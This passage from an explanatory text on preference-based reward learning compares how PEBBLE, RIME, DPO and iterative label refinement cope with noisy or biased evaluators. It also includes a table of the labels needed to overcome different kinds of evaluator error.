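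Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before any feedback and relabels the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, Skip and Equal evaluators, but often performed poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than the perfect evaluator, perhaps because it must choose between nearly equal clips, which teaches the reward model differences that hardly matter.

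The Stoc evaluator follows the same formula that the reward model assumes, so the poor performance with it must come from having too few answers to average out the noise. Poor results with noisy evaluators therefore do not show by themselves that the noise model is wrong. The Mistake evaluator does add misspecification, because the reward model does not account for lapses.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites the B-Pref results as evidence that flipping just 10% of labels can badly damage learning. Its method, built on PEBBLE, ignores labels that strongly contradict the reward model's current prediction and reverses those that contradict it most. Before any feedback arrives, it also trains the reward model to reward exploration, which gives the model a better start. The paper reports that RIME clearly outperformed existing methods when scripted evaluators made random mistakes.

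RIME assumes that wrong labels have larger penalties than correct ones. If the reward model gives every correct label a penalty below 0.1, any flipped label has a penalty of at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. But on a close pair, a correct label and a flipped one may both have a penalty of 0.69. The method therefore works best for slips on easy pairs, where errors do the most harm under the standard loss. It is riskier when evaluators share a bias, because the reward model would learn the biased answer from the majority, and RIME might then discard or reverse the few correct labels that contradict it.

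Scripted evaluators may also be a poor substitute for people. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues as evidence that human data differs observably from data generated under the standard assumptions.

### Language models with unreliable evaluators

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested a more realistic kind of error. They used small language models to evaluate larger ones on maths problems, database code and safe instruction-following. Small models make systematic mistakes, such as faulty reasoning, that do not average out as random flips do. The larger models first learned from examples the small models had written, then trained with DPO on the small models' comparisons.

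DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the models worse. It did help on the maths problems when Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons with correct ones, so the original comparisons were a large part of the problem.

Adjusting the penalty for drifting did not solve the problem. With a low penalty, the models learned the evaluators' mistakes. A high penalty prevented this but also blocked the large changes the models needed to unlearn errors from their first stage of training.

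Ye and colleagues found that unreliable labels needed a higher DPO coefficient, which is hard to explain with a lower β alone. The coefficient combines β with the penalty weight, so it should be lower for noisier evaluators if there are enough labels. Either the models were overfitting a limited number of labels, or the labels contained systematic errors that the formula does not describe.

Ye and colleagues also ran a study with crowdworkers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example responses and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. DPO with a low penalty improved the model quickly and then levelled off, while DPO with a high penalty improved it slowly.

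Ye and colleagues propose an alternative, iterative label refinement, which uses comparisons to improve the training examples. If people prefer a model's response to the original example, the response replaces it, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the revised set. This method did better than DPO both with the crowdworkers and in the simulations. It still needs evaluators to pick the better response more than half the time, so a bias shared by most of them would make the examples worse.

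The results with people most resembled the simulations with poor examples but reliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues infer that comparing these responses was fairly easy even under time pressure. The simulated evaluators were therefore probably less reliable than people on such tasks, though people might do no better on problems they cannot solve themselves.

### Which errors more labels can fix

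The number of labels needed to overcome random noise is easy to calculate. Suppose one response is better than another by 1 unit, and a developer wants enough independent labels for the majority to be right 99% of the time.

| Evaluators | Labels needed | What remains wrong with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | about 20 | Nothing |
| β = 0.5 | about 85 | Only the overall scale, if the developer assumes β = 1 |
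| β = 0.1 | about 2,200 | Only the overall scale, if the developer assumes β = 1 |
| β = 1, with 10% lapses | about 26 | Large gaps look too small |
| β = 1, with a shared bias of 2 units towards the worse response | No number is enough | The ranking |

Lapses increase the number of labels needed to rank this pair by only about six. A developer who needs only the ranking can nearly ignore them, provided that the conditions for recovering it hold. A developer who needs the sizes of large gaps must correct the loss function, because extra labels would only measure the compressed gaps more precisely.

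Collecting more labels also cannot fix problems that arise because some pairs are harder to judge than others, people want different things, or evaluators judge a different quantity from the one the developer measures.

A developer can't tell which of these problems they have by collecting more labels and checking whether the reward model predicts held-out choices better. Predictions improve both when random noise averages out and when the model learns a bias that the held-out evaluators share. In the last row of the table, a model that ranks the pair in the wrong order predicts 73% of new answers correctly, while a model with the right order predicts only 27%.
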